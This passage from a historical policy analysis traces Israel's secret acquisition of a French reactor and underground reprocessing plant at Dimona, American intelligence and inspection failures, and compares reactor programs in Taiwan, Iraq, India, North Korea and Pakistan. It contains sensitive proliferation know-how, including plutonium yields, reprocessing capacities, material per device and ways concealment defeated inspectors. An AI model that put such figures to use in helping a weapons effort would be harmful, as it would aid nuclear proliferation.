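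Experts disagreed about what the new building at Dimona was. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher in California, thought it was probably a reactor, saying it was "very hard to imagine it is anything else", but admitted that the evidence was circumstantial. Others suggested it might be a plant for assembling warheads. According to Israel Hayom's *Satellite images reveal Israel builds new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center* (2025), the building had no containment dome, the usual sign of a heavy-water reactor. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it could be a box-shaped reactor without a dome.

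The Federation of American Scientists' November 2026 survey of Israel's arsenal, which it put at about 90 warheads, also covers the construction at Dimona. According to *Israel Expanding Nuclear Infrastructure and Upgrading Delivery Systems, Researchers Say* (Uniting Now, 2026), the survey describes a partly underground building of several storeys with a main hall of 60 by 40 metres, the largest construction project at Dimona in decades. ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026), a Hebrew news report on the same survey, adds that the old reactor is deteriorating and close to the end of its life, and that a round structure of similar diameter to the reactor appeared at the site in 2026. That makes a replacement reactor more likely than a warhead plant, which would not particularly need a round building.

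## The Dimona reprocessing plant and Israel's first weapons

Israel also needed a reprocessing plant to recover the plutonium from Dimona's used fuel. It bought one from the French company Saint-Gobain and hid it underground, whereas India built its plant at Trombay openly. American scientists visited the Dimona site eight or nine times in the 1960s without finding the plant. It was ready by about 1965, and Israel probably assembled its first two or three devices shortly before the war of June 1967.

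### A separate deal with Saint-Gobain

Saint-Gobain had already built the separation plant at Marcoule for France's own bomb program. At Dimona, its subsidiary Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles built a plant with six underground storeys. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) call the Dimona plant a secret within a secret, because very few of the people who knew about the French-Israeli agreement knew about the plant.

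It isn't clear how involved the French government was in the sale of the reprocessing plant. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reproduces a study of declassified documents, Israel bought the plant directly from Saint-Gobain rather than under the official agreement. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*, add that the official agreement tacitly allowed the purchase. Finkelstein, the former French atomic energy official, told Cohen that he had never seen the contract but did not believe anyone could have built the plant without government approval. He was probably right, since the French state was Saint-Gobain's main customer for such plants.

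The plant is the clearest sign that Dimona was for weapons, because the research and training Israel claimed to be doing there did not require separated plutonium. In 1961 Ben-Gurion told President Kennedy that Israel planned a pilot plant in three or four years to make plutonium for reactor fuel. But Israel had no power reactors, and the plant it had ordered from Saint-Gobain was far bigger than a pilot plant. In 1986 Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, told the *Sunday Times* that Dimona was conceived as a complete weapons complex, with both a reactor and a separation plant.

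The plant, which Israel bought from a firm that had done such work before, was probably also the hardest part for Israel to build alone, though the evidence for this is indirect. Israeli scientists were interested in separation early on. The Nuclear Museum quotes a 1956 letter between project officials about upgrading a small American reactor "to conduct more advanced experiments in plutonium separation", but such experiments are far smaller in scale than a plant that treats tonnes of used fuel. American experts thought in 1964 that Israel would need about two years to build a plant, less than half the time the reactor took. That estimate looks optimistic compared with India's experience. India spent about three years building its plant, probably to an American design, and then roughly five more getting enough plutonium out of it for one device.

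### De Gaulle's attempt to stop the work

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in 1958 and wanted to make peace in Algeria, so he had a reason to placate Arab governments. According to Aronson (2011, *From the “Lavon Affair” to the Six Day War*), he secretly told Israel in May 1960 that he had decided to cancel the 1957 agreement. His main concern was the reprocessing plant. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he later met Ben-Gurion, offered to sell Israel fighter aircraft if it stopped work on reprocessing, and left convinced that the matter was closed.

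Israel spent the next few months negotiating a compromise, which the two governments reached in November:

- France would supply the uranium and the components already on order, and would not insist on international inspection.
- Israel would complete the reactor without French assistance.
- Israel would reveal that the reactor existed.
- Israel would give assurances that it did not intend to make atomic weapons and would not reprocess any plutonium.

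The last of these terms should have ended work on the plant, but French contractors finished both it and the reactor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Cohen told Finkelstein in their interview that he understood Peres and the French foreign minister, Couve de Murville, to have agreed that the French government would withdraw but Saint-Gobain could complete some of its contracts. If so, France accepted a promise not to reprocess while letting a French company build the reprocessing plant.

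According to Finkelstein, the order changed little. Ertaud, the head of the company that managed the project, told him that instructions came from Paris to dismiss all the staff. Ertaud did so, and the same day the Israelis set up another company and hired the same people to finish the job. This account is second-hand and more than thirty years old, but it is consistent with the outcome. Finkelstein thought de Gaulle probably knew that the work was continuing.

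Sources disagree about whether work on the plant was interrupted. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it stopped in 1960 and resumed in 1962, while Cohen and Burr write that Saint-Gobain kept working. The French journalist Pierre Péan, whose 1982 book first revealed the plant, wrote that it was complete around 1965 after some delays, which fits either account. Even if de Gaulle's intervention halted work for two years, it may have delayed the weapons program very little, because the reactor had no used fuel to reprocess before about 1965.

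De Gaulle could have done much more damage to the Israeli project in 1960, because Dimona was still a building site that depended on French engineers, components and uranium. CIRUS had already been running for sixteen years when Canada broke off cooperation with India in 1976.

### How the Americans found the reactor

Washington learned of Dimona during these negotiations. In late July 1960 an employee of the American company that had installed the small reactor at Soreq told the US embassy that the French were building a 60 MW power reactor near Beersheba, which he had heard about from an Israeli oil executive. In September, on a helicopter flight over the Negev, the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, asked about a large construction site in the distance. His host, a treasury official named Addy Cohen, improvised and said it was a textile plant.

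The Americans had missed several earlier clues. U-2 spy planes had photographed the site in 1958. In June 1959 the Norwegian foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission about the sale of heavy water to Israel, but for eighteen months the record of the conversation went no higher than the middle ranks of the commission and the State Department. An official inquiry, described in the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, concluded in January 1961 that parts of the intelligence community had enough information to raise the alarm as early as April 1958.

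Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had discovered Dimona a year or two sooner, its pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. This is plausible, because de Gaulle was already in office by then, and he turned against the project in 1960 without any known American prompting.

After the embassy's report reached the nuclear specialists in Washington, the CIA drew up a list of questions, including whether Israel was building a separation plant. The State Department sent the list out in October with only routine priority. In Paris, a member of the French Atomic Energy Commission flatly denied that the commission was working with the Israelis on a power reactor. He added that no French company could be doing so either, because it would have needed the commission's permission.

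### The report of 2 December 1960

One group of American analysts correctly identified Dimona's purpose almost at once. On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together nuclear specialists from several agencies, produced a report called "Israeli Plutonium Production". The report, which the National Security Archive published in December 2024, described a large reactor near Beersheba and a "plutonium separation plant". Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report to state outright that Dimona would include reprocessing and was for weapons. In every later estimate they have seen, up to the late 1960s, American analysts treated the question as open.

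This knowledge seems to have been lost within days. A formal intelligence estimate of 8 December said that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site, but that the site might also be for research or electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), finished a day later, does not mention a separation plant. The commission's analysts inferred a weapons purpose from the secrecy, and from power lines and a containment dome that seemed too big for a research reactor. They thought the most likely design was a 100 MW heavy-water reactor making 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times what Dimona could produce at first.

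The analysts also estimated that Israel could test a device in 1963 or 1964, within about a year of such a reactor starting. That would have required a separation plant to be ready by then, so the analysts must have assumed there would be one, though they did not list it.

Cohen and Burr find it a mystery that the committee's conclusion disappeared, unless only a few people were allowed to know it. There is a duller possibility. The committee gave no source for the separation plant, and may have deduced it from the fact that a production reactor is of little use without one. A deduction like that is easy to drop when better-placed people contradict it, and on 16 December one did, when Couve de Murville told Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, that France would take back the plutonium. On that account Israel had no need of a separation plant. The statement matched the promises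 Israel had given France the month before, so Couve may have been describing the agreement as it stood on paper. (Herter also asked who was paying. Couve said he assumed the money came from the United States.)

Israel never sent used fuel back. According to Cohen and Burr, it reprocessed the reactor's core every six months. Six months is longer than the three-month cycle in the model of Dimona's early years, but still short enough to produce weapon-grade plutonium.

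### Visits that missed the plant

The Americans who visited Dimona in May 1961 reported that the Israelis had concealed nothing from them. In 1963 Kennedy pressed Ben-Gurion and his successor, Levi Eshkol, to accept visits twice a year, but Eshkol agreed only to "periodic" ones. Saint-Gobain's plant was then under construction, and that September Eshkol told senior ministers he feared the Americans would discover it.

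The January 1964 visit lasted about eleven hours. The Israelis told the team that they had postponed their pilot reprocessing plant indefinitely, and showed them the space where it would have gone. The team believed it had inspected every significant facility. It concluded that, without outside help, Israel would need two or three years to produce its first device after deciding to build weapons, because it would first have to build a separation plant.

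This became the standard American view for the next three years. Analysts thought Israel had yet to decide whether to build the plant, and they were fairly confident they would detect such a decision, but Israel had made it in the 1950s. In October 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after the Israeli elections of November 1965. American officials calculated that in two years without a visit, Israel could build a separation plant and produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices, so they insisted on an earlier date. When Eshkol agreed to an earlier visit, he remarked that Israel could not build a nuclear weapon in two months.

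The State Department then tried to turn the visits into proper inspections. It asked for at least two days on the site, full access to the facilities and their operating records, independent measurements of what the reactor had produced, and the right to verify where any plutonium was. Eshkol refused all of it, saying that the Americans were "invited guests" and that such terms would infringe Israeli sovereignty. President Johnson's administration did not insist.

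The next visit, on Saturday 30 January 1965, was shorter than the last. The Israelis ended it in the late afternoon, before the team had been inside every building. What the team saw suggested that the project was in trouble. Pratt, the director, told them that he had no approved research program or budget for the coming year, and parts of the site were shutting down. Work may have slowed because the United States had offered to help Israel build a different type of reactor to desalinate seawater. The team found "no near term possibility" of a weapons program but recommended another visit within a year.

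Some of the slowdown may have been staged. Cohen and Burr describe weeks of preparation before each American visit. In *The Samson Option* (1991), the journalist Seymour Hersh cited anonymous Israelis who said that the visitors saw a fake control room with misleading readings. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Israelis also bricked up the way down to the underground levels. None of this is officially confirmed, but the Americans toured the site repeatedly without seeing the six-storey plant beneath it.

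The terms Eshkol rejected would have helped more in later years than in 1965. The reactor had hardly run by January 1965, so there was little used fuel to count, and only a search of the buildings could have exposed the reprocessing plant. By 1966 or 1967, inspectors with the operating records could have worked out how much fuel had left the reactor and asked to see it.

Some American officials doubted the visitors' reports. Robert Webber, a physicist and science attaché at the embassy in Tel Aviv, told State Department officials in November 1965 that Dimona made "no sense except as the basis for a weapons project". He saw no sign of a separation plant there but was sure that Israel was working on one "somewhere and somehow". Others in the department, puzzled by a huge project that seemed to be idling, wondered whether it was a bluff to frighten Egypt, or whether France might have agreed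 to supply warheads if an Arab state got the bomb.

### The warning of February 1967

The best chance to find the plant came in early 1967. On 7 February, the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, passed on reports from two Israeli sources that Israel might be much closer to a weapon than Washington had supposed (Cohen 2025, *Of Centrifuges and Subterfuges*). The sources claimed that Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona, that the reactor had been running at full capacity, and that Israel could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks.

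Thomas Hughes, still head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, assessed these claims on 9 March in *Nuclear Developments*. He wrote that his bureau could "neither prove nor disprove" them but found them plausible. One of the scientists who visited in April 1966 had estimated that Israel could install a small plant in 12 to 18 months without any construction visible from outside. The plant might treat 100 kilograms of used fuel a day, enough for one or two bombs a year. Hughes accepted that the visitors' observations, now nearly a year old, were no longer reliable.

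Hughes was more sceptical of another report, which gave the plant a capacity of 250 kilograms a day. He wrote that a plant that size could not have been hidden within the complex as it stood in April 1966. His reasoning was sound for a building above ground, but the plant was underground. Vanunu's figures for the later plant, 51 tonnes of fuel over 242 working days, come to about 210 kilograms a day. That is close to the capacity Hughes rejected, though Israel may have enlarged the plant in between.

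He also saw the importance of some 80 tons of uranium concentrate that Israel had reportedly bought from Argentina and would not discuss. It would supply the extra uranium that frequent fuel changes required. If the concentrate was nearly pure uranium oxide, it contained enough uranium for seven or eight of the reactor's original cores, or about four years' supply at two cores a year.

Hughes doubted the claim of six to eight weeks because the standard estimate for the work was two years. He wanted the next team of visitors to settle the question of the plant. They went in late April and reported that there was "no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction". About a month later, Israel was assembling its first devices. It is not known whether anyone had shown the team Hughes's memorandum.

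### The first plutonium and the first devices

Most accounts put the first separated plutonium in late 1965 or 1966. Péan gives those dates for the start of production. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production* dates the plant's first trial runs to late 1965, and Cohen and Burr date regular production to 1966.

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai, and Israel expected a war it might lose. Cohen and Burr report that Israel planned to explode a nuclear device as a demonstration if its existence was in danger. A small team secretly assembled two or three devices (two, according to Cohen and Burr's 2021 article) for this purpose at another site, using plutonium from the Dimona plant. Israel won the war in six days and did not use the devices. The story became public only in 2017, when the testimony of one of the main participants appeared after his death.

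The reactor could have made enough plutonium for this, though without much to spare. In a normal year it produced 6.9 kilograms if it ran at 26 MW, or 10.3 kilograms at 39 MW. If it ran normally throughout 1965 and 1966, and the plant reprocessed all of that fuel before the crisis, Israel had about 14 kilograms at the lower power or 21 at the higher. At 6 kilograms per device, 14 kilograms is enough for two devices and 21 is enough for three.

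A slower start would have produced less plutonium. If the American visitors of April 1966 were right that the reactor had made at most about 3 kilograms by then, and it ran at 39 MW for the rest of the year, the total would be about 10 kilograms. That is enough for one device at 6 kilograms, or two at the 4.4 kilograms that Vanunu later reported for Israeli weapons. Two devices in June 1967 are therefore plausible even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. Three would have required the reactor to run well almost from the beginning, and at more than its declared power.

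### Cohen's date and Hersh's

Hersh's book gives a later date for the bomb. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's summary, Eshkol put off weapons production even after Dimona was complete, and Moshe Dayan, who became defence minister just before the 1967 war, gave the order to begin in early 1968. Israel then made three to five bombs a year. William Burrows and Robert Windrem, however, write in *Critical Mass* that Israel had two bombs available during the war and that Eshkol had them armed.

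Cohen and Hersh partly describe different events. A team could have assembled two devices by hand in an emergency without any order for regular production, and Dayan could have given that order the following year. Cohen's account of when Israel first had a device it could explode is better supported, because it draws on testimony from a participant that came out 26 years after Hersh wrote.

The accounts of the plant are harder to reconcile. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel reprocessed a core every six months from about 1966. If Eshkol was really holding back, the plant may have done little more than trial runs before 1968, and the plutonium for the 1967 devices would have come from those runs. The Wisconsin Project's statement that Israel had enough plutonium for a bomb "by 1968" fits both versions. Hersh's production rate of five bombs a year is also high. At 6 kilograms each, those bombs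 would take 30 kilograms of plutonium, about three times what the reactor made in its first years.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. In September 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding under which the United States stopped pressing Israel on the matter, and no American president since has acknowledged the Israeli bomb. It therefore remains unconfirmed how much plutonium Israel had separated by June 1967, whether it had two devices or three, and when regular production began. It is also unknown whether the devices would have worked, since Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test.

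Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona was ready at about the time the reactor had fuel for it to treat, whereas the reactor at Trombay was ready years before India had a working plant. For most of the decade, the reactor determined the pace of work at Dimona.

| Date | What happened | What held up the next step |
|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | France and Israel signed the main agreement | Design and preparation of the site |
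| 1958 | Construction began | Building the reactor |
| May to November 1960 | De Gaulle tried to end French help, then accepted a compromise | Politics, if work on the separation plant really stopped until 1962 |
| 1961 to 1963 | Builders completed the reactor after welding problems with its core vessel | The reactor; a finished plant would have had nothing to treat |
| Late December 1963 | The reactor sustained its first chain reaction | Tests at very low power, which made almost no plutonium |
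| Late 1964 to 1965 | The reactor's power rose and Saint-Gobain finished the plant | Time for the first fuel to build up plutonium |
| Late 1965 to 1966 | The plant made trial runs and began separating plutonium | The amount of plutonium, which depended on the reactor |
| May to June 1967 | Israel assembled two or three devices | An order for regular production, which Hersh dates to early 1968 |

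## Similar reactors in other countries, bought and home-built

India and Israel each had an imported reactor, good engineers and leaders who at least wanted the option of a bomb. Because both countries had all three, their histories alone can't show how much the reactor mattered. Among countries with a different mix, Taiwan bought a reactor of the CIRUS type and never made a weapon, and Iraq bought a French reactor that Israel bombed before it began operating. North Korea and Pakistan built production reactors largely by themselves, as India did with Dhruva.

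### Taiwan's Canadian reactor

Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons because it felt very vulnerable, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), and China's first test in October 1964 turned that interest into a program. The military planned to buy a heavy-water reactor, a heavy-water plant and a plutonium separation plant, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a country guide from the Federation of American Scientists. Canada sold Taiwan the reactor, but Taiwan never completed a full-size separation plant.

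The 40 MW Taiwan Research Reactor used natural uranium and was the same model as CIRUS. Construction began in September 1969, and the reactor was operating by April 1973. It stood at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which shared a site and a security fence with the military's research institute. By 1974 the CIA had concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

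The reactor ran until 1988. The best guide to its output is the plutonium that Taiwan later gave up. This came to 79 kilograms, according to *Plutonium Acquisitions*, the US Department of Energy's account of where its stocks came from. That is enough for 13 devices at 6 kilograms each, and more than CIRUS had made by the time of the Indian test if CIRUS ran at 40 per cent of capacity. Over fifteen years, 79 kilograms averages 5.3 kilograms a year, which implies that the Taiwanese reactor also ran at about 40 per cent of capacity. Its actual output was a little higher if some of the fuel never reached the United States.

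Taiwan's plutonium was probably clean enough for weapons. Negroponte (1986), a State Department official, reported in *Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) Spent Fuel* that the reactor discharged 180 fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. If each rod held about 50 kilograms of uranium, as the figures for CIRUS suggest, Taiwan was removing 9 tonnes of uranium a year at a burnup of around 650 MWd per tonne, in the same low range as CIRUS fuel.

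But nearly all of it stayed inside the used fuel. The institute secretly built a small reprocessing laboratory, known as the "hot lab", and tried more than once to get something bigger. American officials intervened each time they noticed. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes three rounds of this:

- In the summer of 1976 the United States protested, and Taiwan declared that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing".
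- In early 1977 a nuclear inspection team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious work at the institute. The State Department demanded that the research turn towards electricity, and the Taiwanese premier agreed in April.
- In 1978 American visitors saw signs of a secret enrichment program, and Washington protested again.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, attributes the failure of the 1977 agreement partly to ambiguities that Taiwan could interpret as it liked. In the 1980s Taiwan secretly began building a fairly large separation plant. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the Taiwanese institute to reach the point where it could produce weapons within three to six months, because the military did not think it could hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than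 that. Scientists were meanwhile working on a weapon design using computer simulations and high-explosive experiments. They had decided early on not to plan for a full-scale nuclear test because the island was too small.

The fuel was piling up all this time. Taiwan had agreed in June 1982 to send all of it to the United States, but nearly four years later Negroponte noted that the reactor had kept running "unabated". He estimated that removing all the fuel would cost around $100 million. The two governments had agreed on who would pay for the Canadian rods, about a fifth of that cost, but not for the rest.

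Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and one of Taiwan's most senior nuclear engineers, had been passing information to the CIA. He defected to the United States in January 1988, according to Cheung's CNN report *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. President Reagan's officials feared that Hau would seize power when Taiwan's ailing president died, and then order a bomb. They made Taiwan close the reactor and abandon the unfinished separation plant, which workers filled with concrete from 50 trucks. The main steps took less than a year, but removing the fuel took longer. In *The risks of the Taiwan research reactor spent fuel project*, the US Department of Energy was still assessing a plan to ship up to 118 more rods.

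Taiwan therefore had a working copy of India's reactor for about as long as India took to get from CIRUS's first chain reaction to its test. Taiwan also had capable scientists, but it had no separation plant of useful size, and it could not risk defying the United States, which repeatedly stopped it from finishing one. It relied on the United States for its defence, and by the mid-1980s it had six nuclear power units running on enriched fuel that the United States could cut off. India accepted serious damage to its power program after 1974, but it did not depend on Canada for its survival.

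Taiwan's intentions were also less definite than its purchases suggest. The Institute for Science and International Security describes the goal as weapons "on demand" and finds little sign of a strategy for using them. Even so, the government had ample motive, since it ordered its scientists to be within six months of a bomb.

### Iraq's French reactor

Iraq first asked France for a graphite reactor, a type suited to a weapons program, that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply a 70 MW research reactor called Osirak and a much smaller one. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly that September that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In April 1979 explosions at a French factory, probably the work of Israeli agents, damaged the reactor cores. On 7 June 1981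 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak before it had operated.

Many politicians and commentators have credited the attack with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam's hands. The political scientist Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, disputed this in 2005, partly because the reactor was poor at making plutonium. He collected estimates of how much it could have made in a year:

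- The CIA thought about 1 kilogram, or up to 10 if Iraq surrounded the core with extra uranium.
- Iraqi scientists thought about 2 kilograms.
- French officials thought about 4 kilograms.
- Israeli officials thought about 8 kilograms.
- Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the attack, thought 25 kilograms.

Tamsett's figure is almost certainly too high. It equals the output of a 70 MW reactor that made a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day and ran at full power every day of the year. Osirak's fuel was 93 per cent uranium-235, so it contained very little uranium-238 to turn into plutonium, and Iraq would have had to add separate uranium. The reactor's ordinary water would also have absorbed more neutrons than heavy water would. Reiter notes that the reactor could in practice have run at only 40 MW. The lower estimates are more plausible, and at 2 kilograms a year Iraq would have needed three years to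 make enough plutonium for one device.

Iraq would also have had difficulty keeping a diversion secret. French technicians were at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could have worked between inspections or kept the inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. His concern about the inspectors is reasonable, but some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

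France's best protection was its control of the fuel. Unlike CIRUS and Dimona, Osirak needed enriched uranium, which Iraq could not make, so France could have stopped the reactor by stopping deliveries. By 1981 Iraq had received only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than the 15 to 18 kilograms that the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives for a first-generation uranium bomb. But Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989, and a French government could have kept supplying fuel for the revenue despite the risk.

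Historians also disagree about what Iraq wanted the reactor for. The Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, but other insiders have called Hamza unreliable. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on newer Iraqi sources and concludes that no weapons program existed before the attack. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center sets out this view, in which Iraq meant to learn from Osirak and later acquire a better reactor that nobody inspected. That plan would have resembled what India did with CIRUS and Dhruva, except that Osirak itself would not have supplied the plutonium.

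After the attack, Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 and became secret. It turned mainly to enrichment, which Braut-Hegghammer considers a harder and slower route, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. Tamsett takes the lack of a bomb by then as proof that the attack worked. Reiter replies that several unsolved problems of weapon design would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

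Iraq also tried to build a reactor by itself. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq secretly began Project 182, a heavy-water reactor based on the same Canadian design as CIRUS. The engineers planned to reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the wreck of Osirak. Their work on making heavy water never got beyond reading the literature and preliminary laboratory measurements, and Iraq dropped the project in about 1988, when it was competing with enrichment for money and staff. Osirak never ran, so it provides little evidence of how much time a working import saves. Project 182 is more useful evidence because it shows how far a well-funded government could be from copying a design then about forty years old.

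### Dhruva

India started from a much better position when it built its second production reactor, Dhruva. Work began in about 1975, soon after Canada had suspended its help, and the reactor sustained its first chain reaction on 8 August 1985. It then had vibration problems, and about 4 tonnes of heavy water overflowed from the core. The International Panel on Fissile Materials dates normal operation to 1988, so India waited about thirteen years from the start of work for a reliable supply of plutonium from Dhruva. The last three of those years resemble the slow start at CIRUS.

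Dhruva's power is 100 MW, two and a half times that of CIRUS. Published estimates that it makes 20 to 25 kilograms of plutonium a year assume it runs at 60 to 75 per cent of capacity. American specialists settled on 40 per cent for the two Indian reactors together, and at that level Dhruva would make about 13 kilograms a year.

India designed the reactor itself, but it had already been operating CIRUS for fifteen years when construction began. Its engineers had a working example next door and knew which parts gave trouble. India probably also bought some components abroad, and it isn't clear how much of the heavy water it made itself.

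### Yongbyon

North Korea had less to build on but finished its reactor sooner. It started work at Yongbyon in the early 1980s and had the reactor running in 1986. It is usually called the 5 MWe reactor, after its electrical output. Its thermal power is about half that of CIRUS.

The choice of design explains much of the speed. The Yongbyon reactor is similar to, but smaller than, those at Calder Hall, a British station that opened in 1956. It uses graphite and natural uranium and is cooled by carbon dioxide, so North Korea needed neither heavy water nor enriched fuel. The Soviet Union helped indirectly, by training North Koreans in nuclear work from the early 1950s and supplying a 2 MW research reactor in 1965. No foreign government is known to have supplied the production reactor.

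North Korea began reprocessing at Yongbyon in 1989, three years after the reactor started, but did not conduct its first nuclear test until October 2006. Production was halted for almost nine of those years because North Korea shut the reactor down in 1994 under an agreement with the United States and did not restart it until 2003. In 2008 it declared that it had separated a total of 31 kilograms of plutonium and had used 2 kilograms in the first test.

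### Khushab

Pakistan's first production reactor, at Khushab in Punjab, took much longer. The country's atomic energy commission studied a reactor of 50 to 70 MW in 1973 and considered CIRUS as a possible model, but the government put the money elsewhere. The project restarted in about 1985, and builders were on the site by 1987.

Albright, Berkhout and Walker (1997), in *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996*, cite a 1993 Russian intelligence report that the reactor was about half finished. An American official told one of them in December 1994 that it could be ready in 1996 but that a lot of work remained. Construction was still going on in November 1995, so the March 1996 start given in some accounts looks early. The International Panel on Fissile Materials dates the start of operation to 1998 and the first separated plutonium to 2000.

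Pakistan had foreign help with reprocessing. Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, which had built the underground plant at Dimona, worked with the Belgian company Belgonucléaire on a pilot plant near Islamabad in the early 1980s. France had also begun a larger plant at Chashma but abandoned it under international pressure. The pilot plant could handle 20 to 40 tonnes of fuel a year, but for more than fifteen years Pakistan had no uninspected reactor to supply it. Its one large heavy-water reactor, a Canadian power station at Karachi, was under safeguards.

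Pakistan also had little need to produce plutonium quickly. It had been making highly enriched uranium since about 1983, using centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from Europe, and its 1998 tests probably all used uranium. Albright and colleagues thought Pakistan wanted plutonium mainly for smaller warheads that would fit on missiles.

Pakistan then built three more reactors of similar size at the same site. The second took eight or nine years, the third about seven and the fourth about four, roughly as fast as Canada had built one in Taiwan.

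### Construction times compared

Times in the table run from the start of construction where that date is available, and otherwise from the supply agreement. The last column gives the first sign that a reactor was useful for making plutonium, a milestone that varies between reactors.

| Reactor | Origin | Thermal power | Counted from | Start-up | Years | First useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
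| CIRUS | Bought from Canada | 40 MW | April 1956 (agreement) | July 1960 | 4¼ | Full power in October 1963 |
| Dimona | Bought from France | About 40 MW | 1958 | December 1963 | 5 to 6 | Higher power in late 1964 or 1965 |
| Taiwan | Bought from Canada | 40 MW | September 1969 | April 1973 | 3½ | Plutonium in fuel, but no large-scale separation |
| Osirak | Bought from France | 70 MW | 1975 (agreement) | Never | Unfinished after 5 to 6 | None |
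| Dhruva | Home-built | 100 MW | About 1975 | August 1985 | 10 | Normal running in 1988 |
| Yongbyon | Home-built | 20–25 MW | Early 1980s | 1986 | About 4 to 6 | Reprocessing in 1989 |
| Khushab-1 | Home-built | 40–50 MW | 1985 to 1987 | 1996 to 1998 | 9 to 13 | Separated plutonium in 2000 |
| Khushab-2 | Home-built | 40–50 MW | 2001 or 2002 | 2010 | 8 to 9 | No published date |
| Khushab-3 | Home-built | 40–50 MW | 2006 | 2013 | 7 | No published date |
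| Khushab-4 | Home-built | 40–50 MW | 2011 | 2015 | 4 | No published date |

The three imported reactors that ran took between three and a half and six years to start. Of the home-built reactors, Dhruva and the first Khushab reactor took about twice as long, but the small graphite reactor at Yongbyon did not, which shows that building at home need not be slow. There are too few cases for an average to mean much.

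The builders also worked under different conditions. An engineer in 1985 could read far more about reactors than one in 1956, but had a harder time buying parts because suppliers had tightened their rules after the Indian test. Some builders also had less urgent need of a reactor. India already had plutonium from CIRUS while it was building Dhruva, and Pakistan had uranium for its bombs, so either might have built its reactor faster without another source of bomb material. Dhruva was also larger than the others, which probably added time.

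On the other hand, India needed ten years for Dhruva even after learning from CIRUS, an imported reactor, and a country without that experience might have needed longer. The later Khushab reactors show how much a country can learn from its first attempt.

The table also leaves out unfinished reactors, which were mostly home-built. Neither Project 182 nor a graphite reactor that the Brazilian army was designing in the 1980s has a completion date. The Brazilian design was originally for 20 MW, enough to produce about 4 kilograms of plutonium a year. The army later cut it to 2 MW, and Albright and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s few people expected Brazil to build the reactor.

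## How many years the imports saved

Building a reactor at home often took longer than buying one, but the extra years delay a bomb only if a lack of plutonium is holding up the program. If the scientists have not finished a design, or the government has not told them to build a bomb, a late reactor may cause no delay.

### The later of two dates

A country can assemble its first device once it has enough separated plutonium, a finished design and a decision to build. The last of these sets the date. If the plutonium is ready before the design and decision are both in place, the program has slack, which is the time between the two.

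Suppose a program has S years of slack, and its plutonium arrives D years late because the country had to build its own reactor. The slack absorbs the first S years, and only the rest of the delay affects the device:

*delay to the first device = D − S, or zero if S is larger than D*

The table gives the delay to the device, in years, for a range of values.

| Plutonium late by (D) | No slack | 1 year of slack | 3 years of slack | 4½ years of slack |
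|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 years | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1½ |
| 8 years | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3½ |
| 10 years | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5½ |

D is hard to choose because it depends on what the buyer would have done instead. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, warns that counterfactual history soon becomes implausible unless it starts from a small change to real events. For Israel, such a change is easy to find, since Bourgès-Maunoury could have refused to sign a back-dated letter on his first morning out of office. For India, Canada could have demanded the return of all used fuel, and Bhabha could have turned the offer down. Either buyer might then have found another supplier and lost a year or two. The estimates below mostly assume that the buyer would have had to build alone, so they are closer to upper limits.

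### India's slack

India had enough plutonium for one device by about the end of 1969 and tested in May 1974, so it had roughly 4½ years of slack.

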